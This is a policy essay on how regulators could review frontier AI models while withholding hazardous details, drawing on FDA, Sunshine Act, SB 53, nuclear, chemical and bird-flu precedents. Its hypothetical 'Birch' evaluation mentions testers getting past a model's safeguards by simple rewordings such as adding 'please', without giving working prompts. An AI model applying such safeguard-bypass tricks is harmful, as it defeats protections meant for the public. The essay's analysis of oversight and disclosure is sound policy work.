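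Reports differ on how exclusive the preview was. Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" had attended the August meeting alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia is also a leading developer of open-weight models, so open-weight developers had at least one powerful representative there. Both accounts may be true, since a few small companies could have attended one meeting while most were left out. Attendees also disagreed about how useful the meeting was, and some told Mitchell that they had received little guidance on how the framework would work.

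### The testing center and the White House

Until 2026, the most visible government tester was CAISI, a civilian center that used to publish its findings. Trump's order doesn't name the center and gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. The center has since been renamed and has had a difficult year.

One director of the center was fired within days of his appointment in April, possibly by the White House, though the Associated Press doesn't say who made the decision. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports.

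In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press said the center was reporting informally to the White House. It cited two former government officials, who wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry.

An earlier report is consistent with the two anonymous sources' account, which would be weak evidence alone. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. Neither report includes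 an example of the White House changing a test result.

A White House official attributed the October plan to coordination problems. The concern is reasonable, because the June order involves at least half a dozen agencies and offices. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. More money would help, since the Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, which is lower than Sexton's figure and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

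The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had established a task force on AI and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. Neither step protects a tester who finds a serious problem in a model that the White House wants released. Now that the center has stopped publishing, its staff have no outlet comparable to FDA reviewers' briefing documents.

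### Tests, rules and verdicts

Chilson, who could accept a classified benchmark, also told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The distinction is a useful one, because the harm from publication varies a lot between parts of the review:

| Part of the review | What publication could give away |
|---|---|
| Test problems and the model's answers | Methods of attack, and a chance to train on the test |
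| Exact threshold for a covered model | A score for developers to stay just below |
| Procedure, deadlines and grounds for a decision | Very little |
| Verdict on a particular model | That an unreleased model is worth stealing |

The case for cleared officials concerns the first row of the table. The government has reason to hide what an analyst knows about the hackers inside the water utility, but that reason doesn't extend to the analyst's deadline or to which official reads the report. Companies need this information to prepare for a review, and publishing it would help the hackers very little.

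It is less clear whether NSA should publish the threshold. If it announced that any model solving 40 of its 50 problems was covered, a developer might train its model to solve 39. NSA could instead describe the threshold in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the scoring secret. A startup could then make a reasonable guess about whether its model was covered.

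The timing of a published verdict matters, because announcing that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking would attract thieves and might reveal a weakness before defenders had fixed it. Both risks shrink once the developer has released the model and the patches are out. NSA could then publish one page giving the dates of the review, whether the model was covered, what kinds of danger the testers looked for, whether any serious concern remained, and whether the developer disagreed. The public would have learned from such a page about Fable 5 what had changed between the June order and its withdrawal, without seeing a description of the jailbreak.

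Readers would still have to take NSA's word for the verdict. Cotra raises the same objection to audits, but it is stronger here because an auditor can publish some of its evidence. Readers would also have to trust that someone had argued the other side. A developer with cleared staff could challenge NSA's results in private, but Trump's order contains no procedure for that, and the developer could not take classified results to the press. The framework may include a way to appeal, but only people who have read it know whether it does.

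## Whether dangerous details can be separated from the safety evidence

Auditors and cleared officials both withhold evidence partly because some of it is dangerous. FDA has a similar problem with trade secrets, which it handles by redacting them and letting everyone debate the rest. Open hearings on AI would be much easier to hold if a regulator could do the same with hazardous details.

Mistakes would be more serious with frontier AI, though. If FDA accidentally published the recipe for a tablet's coating, the manufacturer would lose money, and a court could estimate how much. A regulator that accidentally published a working method of attacking hospital software could cause the deaths of patients who had nothing to do with the review. Investigators might never identify the attacker, and no payment would make up for the deaths.

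A company also has its own reasons to protect its trade secrets, because disclosing them mainly hurts the company, so FDA doesn't have to search for secrets in a document that the sponsor has marked for public release. An AI developer that carelessly released dangerous details would mainly hurt other people, and it might even want to publish a dangerous result to show how capable its model is. The regulator would therefore have to check every document, including those the developer was happy to release.

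Some hazardous details become harmless fairly quickly. A software flaw is of little use to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, so a regulator could publish it after a delay. But instructions for making a virus more dangerous might never be safe to publish.

### Whether the closing rules reach dangerous details

FDA can close part of a committee meeting only on grounds in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. FDA's own rule, 21 C.F.R. 14.27, also forbids closing a session on any matter the rule doesn't designate.

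The Sunshine Act has ten exemptions (full text on the government's govinfo site). None covers information simply because it could help someone hurt the public. The only one that mentions danger to life protects law enforcement personnel, and it applies only to investigatory records. A regulator would have to fit a hazardous detail into an exemption that Congress wrote for another purpose.

The exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information would probably happen to cover many hazardous details, because a developer that discovers a way around its own safeguards will usually keep it private and could lose customers if it got out. But the exemption applies to information "obtained from a person", so it fits less well if government testers made the discovery. And because it protects commercial interests rather than public safety, it wouldn't cover a dangerous method that the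 developer didn't mind publishing.

Another exemption covers information that officials have properly classified in the interests of national defense or foreign policy. A method of attacking the power grid might well qualify, but panel members would then need security clearances to discuss it. In FindLaw's text, FDA's rule doesn't include classified material among the subjects that may ordinarily be discussed in closed session, or specify who could attend a session about it. A lawyer could still argue that the rule allows closing on any ground in the Sunshine Act, because it refers to the Act's whole list. The word "ordinarily" also suggests that the named subjects are only the usual ones.

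An agency may also close a meeting if premature disclosure would likely "significantly frustrate" an action it proposes to take. A regulator about to order a developer to fix a flaw could reasonably say that publishing the flaw first would defeat the purpose. But the exemption no longer applies once the agency has told the public the content or nature of the proposed action, and the notice of a hearing might do that.

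Congress could solve most of the problem by using the exemption for information that another statute protects. That statute must either leave officials no choice about withholding the information or set particular criteria for withholding it. An AI law could therefore define hazardous details and tell the regulator to keep them out of open sessions. The Sunshine Act already has an exemption for reports on the examination of banks, but it covers anything contained in or related to those reports, so copying it for AI would let the regulator withhold sample sizes as well as methods of attack.

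The law would also have to forbid the disclosure of dangerous details, as well as allow meetings to be closed. *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, describes the Act's exemptions as "permissive, not mandatory". Separate rules stop FDA from revealing trade secrets. Without similar rules for dangerous details, an unclassified method of attack could have weaker legal protection than a trade secret about a tablet's coating.

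### Dividing an evaluation record

Suppose a developer called Birch wants to know whether its new model could teach untrained people to open a type of safe that pharmacies use. Birch has promised to delay the release if the model raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. It recruits 200 people and gives each of them three days to open a safe. All of them may search the web, and half may also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Of the 100 people without the model, 8 open the safe, compared with 21 of the 100 who have it.

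Birch's record could be divided like this:

| Part of the record | What the public panel gets | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the model helps untrained people open the safe | Nothing |
| Threshold | A gain of more than 10 percentage points | Nothing |
| Study design | Random assignment, three days, web access for everyone | Nothing |
| Sample size | 100 people in each group | Nothing |
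| Aggregate result | 8 successes without the model, 21 with it | Nothing |
| Test items | The kind of safe and how Birch chose it | The make and the exact tasks |
| Transcripts | How often the model's advice was right | The advice |
| Safeguard weaknesses | One kind of rewording worked in 6 of 40 attempts | The wording, at least until Birch fixes the problem |

The panel could have a good argument in public about whether Birch crossed its limit, without anyone having to explain how to open a safe. The success rate rose by 13 points, which is above the limit. But with 100 people in each group, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 23 points. Birch could say that the result doesn't show it crossed the limit. The regulator's reviewers could answer that Birch promised to act on the measured gain, and that a real burglar may have more than three days to practice.

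The transcripts are harder to do without. If most of the 21 people followed a web video that the model had recommended, the model matters less than the result suggests. Birch and the regulator could each choose a reader to go through the transcripts separately and sort the successes by cause. The public would get the counts and learn how often the readers disagreed. It might also get short descriptions of individual attempts with the advice left out. FDA does something similar with drug trials. It treats a description of individual patients' outcomes as a summary, which it normally publishes, and withholds only the complete listings.

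FDA lets every committee member read trade secrets. An AI regulator should probably share hazardous details with fewer members, because each additional reader could leak them or lose a laptop that contains them. Two or three members could read the transcripts and answer the others' questions.

This division fails when the argument is about the test items. Suppose a locksmith tells the panel that Birch chose an unusually difficult safe so that the model would look less helpful than it is. The panel can't judge this without knowing which safe Birch used. If the locksmith signed a secrecy agreement, the panel could let him examine the safe, but he could then tell the public only whether he still objected, not why. FDA's closing rule would let members discuss this part of the argument in a closed session, since they couldn't separate it from the secret. The public would then miss the discussion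 that decided whether the test was valid.

Birch could reduce this problem by testing two safes, keeping the details of one secret, and publishing everything about the other after the manufacturer had replaced it. Outsiders could then see whether Birch chose and scored its published tests sensibly, but they would have to assume it had taken as much care with the secret ones.

### A biology trial with little to redact

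Something close to Birch's experiment has taken place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped people with little laboratory experience carry out the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

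Hong and colleagues removed most of the danger when they designed the experiment. Participants made a harmless virus that carried the gene for a green fluorescent protein, and the researchers chose materials for each task that didn't combine into anything dangerous. They could then publish the question, the design, the criteria for success, the sample size, the results, the analysis plan and the computer code.

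Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference, and a developer could quote that finding as reassurance. A critic could respond with other details from the same paper. The researchers had expected about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the other group to succeed. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

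Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success after the experiment had ended, but before they found out who had been in which group. They explain that the original target was unrealistic given the small quantities of material they had supplied. A hostile questioner on a panel could ask how many people would have passed under the original target, and they could answer with a number.

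Because the trial used harmless materials, it also can't show whether a model knows what makes a dangerous virus different from a harmless one, which may be what worries biosecurity experts most. It tested models from mid-2025, so its result is only weak evidence of how dangerous current ones are.

The list of public materials doesn't include the chat logs, which Hong and colleagues describe in general terms. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences for another task. Without the logs, an outsider can't check whether a better question would have produced the right sequence, which a panel reviewing a newer model would want to know.

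An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. There is no sign that the representatives suppressed anything, and a developer trying to hide an awkward trial would be unlikely to allow this much detail. Still, a regulator that relied on such boards would want to choose the members itself.

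### Disclosing weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptography that protects online banking and email provides two very different examples. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. The Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

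Anthropic published the whole method and code demonstrating it. Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack couldn't hurt anyone. The company had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government. In this case a reviewer would have had nothing hazardous to remove.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the code mattered because models are good at producing results that look right and aren't. With the code, anyone can run the HAWK attack for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic published a second attack at the same time, on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. This attack is much harder to check because it would take too many steps for anyone to run. Anthropic says two of its researchers needed nearly a month to become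 confident that the method was correct.

If an attack can be run in practice, a panel could confirm the danger without learning the method. It could create a secret key, give the developer only what a real attacker would have, and see whether the developer could recover the key. Anthropic used a similar check on a third attack, against a shortened version of another cipher. A panel couldn't test the AES result this way because the evidence is the mathematical argument itself. A redacted version would leave the panel with little more than Anthropic's claim and the opinion of whoever had read the original.

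Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. That question had arisen in practice by December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

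The public had already spent three days guessing. On December 2, three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but a hospital's security manager would have had trouble knowing what to do. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

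The agencies also left people unsure which discovery they meant. Anthropic had published a paper that Monday about a theoretical attack on the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which people were already using (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it was new and valid, but he wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer.

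Whitehouse's statement is useful evidence because he works for a government agency with expertise in the subject, he gave his name, and neither company employs him. But his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't say whether the British had checked the mathematics themselves. When journalists asked why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred them to the NSA.

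The agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by saying on December 2 that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's paper and that the newer standards were unaffected. Anthropic and OpenAI published both facts three days later without revealing anything about the method. People could also follow the main advice, to move to the newer standards quickly, without knowing why the old ones were weak.

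Naming the algorithm is a harder decision. In Birch's case the question and the result were safe to publish, but here the result alone might be a valuable hint. Green points out that the HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly and required no fundamentally new mathematics. If the new weaknesses are similar, a rival laboratory that knew where to look might find them quickly. But Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others may do so without a hint. Secrecy would then delay them only for a limited time.

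A panel could still have publicly discussed one of the models behind these findings, including how often it succeeded at such work and whether the safeguards would stop a customer from repeating it. But the panel couldn't have asked how much damage an attack would do, because an honest answer would reveal a good deal about the algorithm.

### Who decides what to remove

FDA can reject a sponsor's redactions, but California lets the developer decide what to redact. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish its safety framework and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.

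SB 53 lets the developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Of these grounds, only public safety is missing from the Sunshine Act. The developer must describe the kind of material it has removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. But the redaction clause doesn't require anyone in the state government to approve the redactions before publication. The law firm ZwillGen expects companies' legal teams to assess what to withhold, and warns that excessive redaction could make their disclosures less useful.

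Omissions may hide more information than redactions do. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the developer writes them. If Birch left its safe experiment out of a summary, there would be no redaction to justify. Birch would have broken the law only if the omission meant that it had failed to summarize a required assessment or had made a materially false or misleading statement. The ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to those made reasonably and in good faith. A drug company's omission is much easier to spot, because FDA's reviewers write their own briefing document from the full data.

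The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

Little is publicly known about how developers have used the redaction clause since Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, partly because of the law's design. Developers send reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain either through a records request. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that the state's anonymized summaries don't begin until January 2027.

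Outside assessments of SB 53's first year mostly concern verification. In January, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticized the law for providing "disclosure of intent" when the risks call for verified compliance. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and approve of how it combines trust in the companies' expertise with government checks. But they also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. So far, the state has trusted companies' redactions much more than it has checked them.

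### Embarrassing results and dangerous ones

Dangerous results are often embarrassing too. If testers got past Birch's safeguards by adding the word "please", publishing the trick would help burglars, and admitting how simple it was would hurt Birch's sales. Birch would have a good reason to remove the wording, but it might also remove the sentence saying that the safeguards had failed, to protect its sales.

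Excessive redaction can happen without any dishonesty. An employee who releases a passage that later helps an attacker could be blamed for a disaster, while nobody is likely to notice an unnecessary redaction. Officials have the same incentive, and the White House withheld every page of its AI framework partly on national security grounds.

A claim of danger is also harder to challenge than a claim of commercial harm. A judge can ask what a competitor would do with a list of suppliers, but someone who hasn't seen an attack method can't easily argue that it is harmless, and may look reckless for asking to see it.

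A regulator could start by defining the harm narrowly. The courts' old test for commercial secrets didn't count bad publicity as harm, and a rule on hazardous details shouldn't either. The rule could require a developer to explain who might use a passage to hurt people and how much it would add to the information they could already find. California's SB 53 has a similar test for the second point in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form.

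The regulator should also hold developers to their public statements. FDA warns sponsors that they will have difficulty claiming an exemption from disclosure for anything they plan to discuss in the open part of a meeting. Similarly, a developer that advertises its model's skill at finding software flaws shouldn't be able to call the success rate too dangerous to publish.

A judge would still have to settle disagreements. Once a sponsor sues over a disputed passage, FDA withholds it until the case is resolved. That default suits hazardous details even better than trade secrets, since nobody can take back a published method. When an agency directly covered by the Sunshine Act closes a meeting, the Act puts the burden of proof on the agency and lets the judge read the transcript in private. It also does not authorize the agency to withhold information from Congress. An AI law could copy these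 provisions, although a judge would probably need a technical adviser with no ties to the developer.

Redactions could also expire. Birch's "please" trick could become public once Birch had fixed the safeguard. The date might be difficult to choose, as the cryptography findings show. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publishing as soon as the two companies were safe could expose many others, so someone with no stake in the date would have to review it.

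Finally, the regulator could check a random sample of redactions. SB 53 already makes developers keep the unredacted versions for five years. An outside expert could compare a tenth of the removed passages with the reasons given, and publish the number that had no good reason. A developer wouldn't know which passages the expert would read, so hiding a result just because it was embarrassing would carry some risk. This check wouldn't catch a test that the developer had left out of its records. The expert would need access to the company's systems, as METR has at Anthropic, to find such a test.

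## How nuclear, chemical and virus research reviews handled dangerous information

US officials had to handle dangerous details in public reviews long before they began testing AI models. Opponents of a nuclear license have a right to argue against it, but the plant's security plan could help a thief. People who live near a chemical plant want to know how far a toxic cloud could travel, but a terrorist might want the same information. Virologists expect a paper to explain how an experiment worked, even if the paper is about a more contagious flu virus.

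### Letting an opponent's lawyer read the security plan

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear plants. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a license may affect can ask for a hearing. The request must include at least one "contention", a specific objection backed by facts or expert opinion. If the NRC accepts one, a three-member licensing board usually hears the case, and the commissioners who head the agency can review its decision. This process is much closer to a trial than an FDA committee meeting is, since opponents can demand documents, submit testimony and eventually go to court.

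Much of a nuclear plant's security plan is Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but legally protected. To read it, a person must be trustworthy and have a "need to know".

The NRC had to apply these rules after February 2003, when Duke Energy asked to test four fuel assemblies at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. The fuel contained plutonium from the US weapons program, and someone could have used it in a bomb before the reactor irradiated it. Duke wanted exemptions from some of the security rules for such material. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League objected.

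The league's lawyer, Diane Curran, and its technical expert, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, both had security clearances. They signed nondisclosure affidavits, and in December 2003 the licensing board issued a protective order, which restricts what people may do with the documents they see. Curran and Lyman then read Duke's security proposal.

They also asked for the confidential parts of NRC's recent security orders, including details of the attack that a plant must be able to repel. They argued that without these they would have to guess what standard Duke had to meet. The board agreed to give them the unclassified documents, but NRC (2004) overruled it. The commissioners held that a person needs to know something only if it is "indispensable" to their case, and that wanting it for context isn't enough. They reasoned that every additional reader makes a leak more likely,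 even if all of them have clearances.

The commissioners also told licensing boards to let NRC's staff decide first on access, and to give that decision considerable deference. This is a serious weakness, because the staff were arguing against the league in the same case and so had the first say over what their opponent could read. When the board ordered the staff to let Curran and Lyman attend a private meeting with Duke, the staff canceled the meeting. The commissioners later ruled that the board had no power to give that order.

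The board heard the security case behind closed doors over four days in January 2005. Louis Zeller, a league official, could not attend his own group's hearing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure*. Curran compared her position to describing an elephant after touching a few parts of it blindfolded. The league confirmed in *Anti-Plutonium Campaign Wins Concessions* that only she and Lyman had seen the protected papers. The league therefore had to trust its lawyer to argue from evidence she couldn't describe to it.

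The board approved Duke's exemptions but set four conditions, which included running exercises to show that guards could stop a theft. It sided with the league on how to read a published regulation that requires a plant to be ready for attackers who can operate as "two or more teams". Duke and NRC's staff thought that preparing for two teams was enough, but the board held that Duke had to prepare for more than two as well.

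The public got a redacted version of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005) 39 days after the board issued the sealed original. It includes almost all of the board's reasoning about the regulation, but rows of X's cover the security details. Readers can learn that Duke had to change a procedure for everyone at the plant, including its security officers, but not what the change was.

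In June 2005 the commissioners disapproved all four conditions, although neither side had appealed. Their *Memorandum and Order* (2005) found that the board had overestimated how attractive the fuel would be to thieves, and that Duke's guards could defeat both of the attacks the league had described. It did not discuss the conditions in detail because it was public. Outsiders cannot judge whether the board or the commissioners read the evidence better. But the league had at least got an independent panel to test Duke's plan, and Duke had carried out the extra measures before the commissioners called them unnecessary.

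### The closed hearing that NRC refused

Opponents of a storage site in California had less success. In December 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local nonprofit, wanted the NRC to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the surrounding area. The group relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions.

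NRC refused to consider terrorism in that review. One of its reasons was that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security issues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reason in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). Judge Thomas accepted that security concerns might require NRC to change its procedures, but said they did not excuse it from doing the review. He added that the need to keep information from the public did not explain why NRC wouldn't listen to information the public wanted to give it.

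NRC's staff then wrote a new assessment. They concluded that even the worst plausible attack would expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for a nuclear worker. They disclosed that they had considered a large aircraft hitting the site and ground assaults, but kept the specific scenarios secret. The group's expert had described a fire that could contaminate a large area. The group inferred from the low dose figure that the staff had left out this fire, and asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could check.

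The NRC refused again. The commissioners argued that there was no limit to the attacks people could imagine, that nobody could debate them properly without disclosing secret threat assessments, and that the risk of sharing those assessments outweighed the benefit even under a protective order. But they made the staff release redacted documents, list the sensitive papers they had used, and name the legal exemption for each. The group could challenge the exemptions, and it could argue in public about contaminated land and nonfatal illnesses, but not about which attacks the staff should have studied.

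In October 2008 the commissioners ruled against the group. Their *Memorandum and Order* (2008) states that they had read the secret papers themselves and found the staff's choice of attacks reasonable. Gregory Jaczko, the only commissioner to dissent, wrote that the commissioners had not set up a process for reviewing the papers together, and that he knew of no discussion among them about what they had found.

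Jaczko had also asked the staff a technical question about the fire. They told him they couldn't discuss it because the answer was Safeguards Information, but later in the same session they admitted they couldn't answer without hiring a contractor. The staff assured the commissioners that they knew about the fire scenario and that it didn't change their conclusion. But at least once, they had used secrecy to avoid a question they didn't know how to answer. A cleared opponent with the right expertise might have exposed this much earlier.

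The group went back to the Ninth Circuit and lost. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011), Judge Thomas held that neither the National Environmental Policy Act nor the Atomic Energy Act required a closed hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse one even if the group's lawyer and expert had the right clearances and the agency had procedures for one. The group had not disputed that the papers were legally exempt from disclosure, so the court assumed they were.

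The commissioners had said the case differed from earlier ones in which they shared secret papers, because opponents in those cases claimed that a plant would break the NRC's security rules. Mothers for Peace challenged only the environmental review. An opponent's access therefore depended on which law it invoked, as well as on how dangerous the papers were.

NRC still issues access orders for protected papers. In a notice about a planned nuclear fuel factory, NRC (2023) gave possible opponents ten days to request such papers. An April 2026 notice on license changes at Catawba and several other plants contains a similar order (NRC, 2026). Protective orders can cover too much. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS) and Public Citizen, which opposed a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico, complained that NRC's staff had proposed an order that would in effect close the whole proceeding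 to the public.

Parties may soon have less time to argue over access to documents. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC proposed to finish most contested hearings within 8 to 14 months and to reduce the exchange of documents between the parties. At Catawba, the parties were still disputing access to individual documents a year after the first protective order. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave October 20 as the expected date for the final rule.

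### Reading rooms for chemical disasters

Congress restricted how people could read and copy dangerous information about chemical plants, but didn't require them to have security clearances. The Clean Air Act requires plants with large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan describes a worst-case accident and estimates how far the chemical would spread and how many people live within that distance.

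EPA originally planned to publish all of this online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would let a terrorist find the plants where an attack would kill the most people. Environmental groups replied that neighbors needed the information to press companies for safer chemicals, and that hiding a hazard did not reduce it. Both arguments have merit, because the same population figure could help a resident decide whether to worry and help an attacker choose a target.

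In 1998, EPA decided not to post the scenarios, but anyone could still have requested them under FOIA and put them online. Congress prevented this with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Fear of terrorists using the internet drove the restrictions, according to EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules*. In the Congressional Record, a House supporter called the bill a balanced measure that would inform local people while protecting national security.

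Under the law, officials may give the public the scenario sections of the plans only in ways the government has approved. The EPA and the Department of Justice set out those ways in August 2000. The government opened 55 reading rooms in federal buildings around the country, where visitors show identification, sign in and read the scenarios on paper. They may take notes but can't photocopy or photograph the pages.

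A visitor can read the scenarios for about ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for plants that could affect the area where they live or work. This is probably enough for someone who wants to know about a nearby plant, but not for a researcher who wants to compare the whole industry, since reading the scenarios for all of the roughly 12,000 plants now covered would take about a century. There is little public evidence of how many people have used the rooms, or whether anything they read led a company to change its chemicals.

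EPA has the complete plans, and state and local officials can get the scenarios for official purposes such as emergency planning. Nobody else can easily contest the scenarios, because there is no hearing. A resident who thinks a company has underestimated a potential toxic cloud can take notes to a journalist or the fire department, but the company doesn't have to respond. Congress did once require a public meeting, which plants that had filed plans had to hold by February 5, 2000, according to FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*.

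The law did more to restrict information than to make plants harder to attack. It required the Justice Department to study how well the plants were protected, with an interim report due in August 2000. Congress didn't receive that report until May 2002, eight months after the September 11 attacks. The reading rooms had opened long before then, so the government had limited what residents could learn without first finding out how vulnerable the plants were.

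### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams of virologists submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, mainly in Wisconsin. Each team had produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had partly funded both studies.

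The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the papers were safe to publish. The board is a panel of outside experts that operates under FACA, like FDA's advisory committees, but it reviewed the papers in private. Its members read both manuscripts in full, and in December 2011 they advised the authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this advice, but the journals held the papers back while they considered it.

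The plan depended on sending the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but no system for doing so existed. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and stop them from passing the details on. Redaction also came rather late, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta and reviewers had read the manuscripts. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu experts, who preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

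The board met in private again in late March. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned both lead authors and received a classified briefing. They then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. They explained that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to endanger the public. They had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and they worried that withholding data would damage international cooperation on flu. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, a point many people had misunderstood.

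These are reasonable grounds for changing a decision, but the process was less reassuring. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favored publication. The authors could defend their work in person, but nobody had the job of arguing against them. The six dissenters could ask questions, but they had no staff to prepare a rival analysis of the kind FDA's reviewers write.

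While the papers were under review, the public received the board's recommendations, reasons and vote counts, but no transcript. It got the complete papers in May and June. Fouchier also needed an export license from the Dutch government before he could send *Science* his final version. He objected but applied, and the government granted it. Unlike the American board, which could only advise him, Dutch officials could legally have stopped him.

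### What an AI regulator could copy

A regulator could easily adopt Diablo Canyon's practice of listing each secret paper with a legal reason for withholding it. The regulator could require such a list from a developer whether or not the model needed a license, and have an independent official check the reasons. Critics of the review would then at least know which tests existed. California's law makes developers describe the kind of material they redact, which is less informative than a list of every withheld document.

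The 2006 ruling also suggests that reviewers who can't share evidence should still accept it from outsiders. A security researcher who thinks testers have missed a way around a model's safeguards could submit the idea confidentially, and the testers would have to answer it in writing in the sealed record. An outside expert should then read the answer, since Jaczko's experience shows that an unsupported assurance may be worth little.

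Reading rooms would suit information that is dangerous mainly in bulk. A single report that an AI agent had broken into a hospital's network might do little harm once the hospital had fixed the flaw, but a searchable list of every such hospital would help attackers find weak targets. A reading room would not protect a working method of attack, because a visitor could write it down. Reading rooms don't need a licensing law either, but they do need a law that makes companies file the reports. No federal law yet requires developers to file their full evaluation records.

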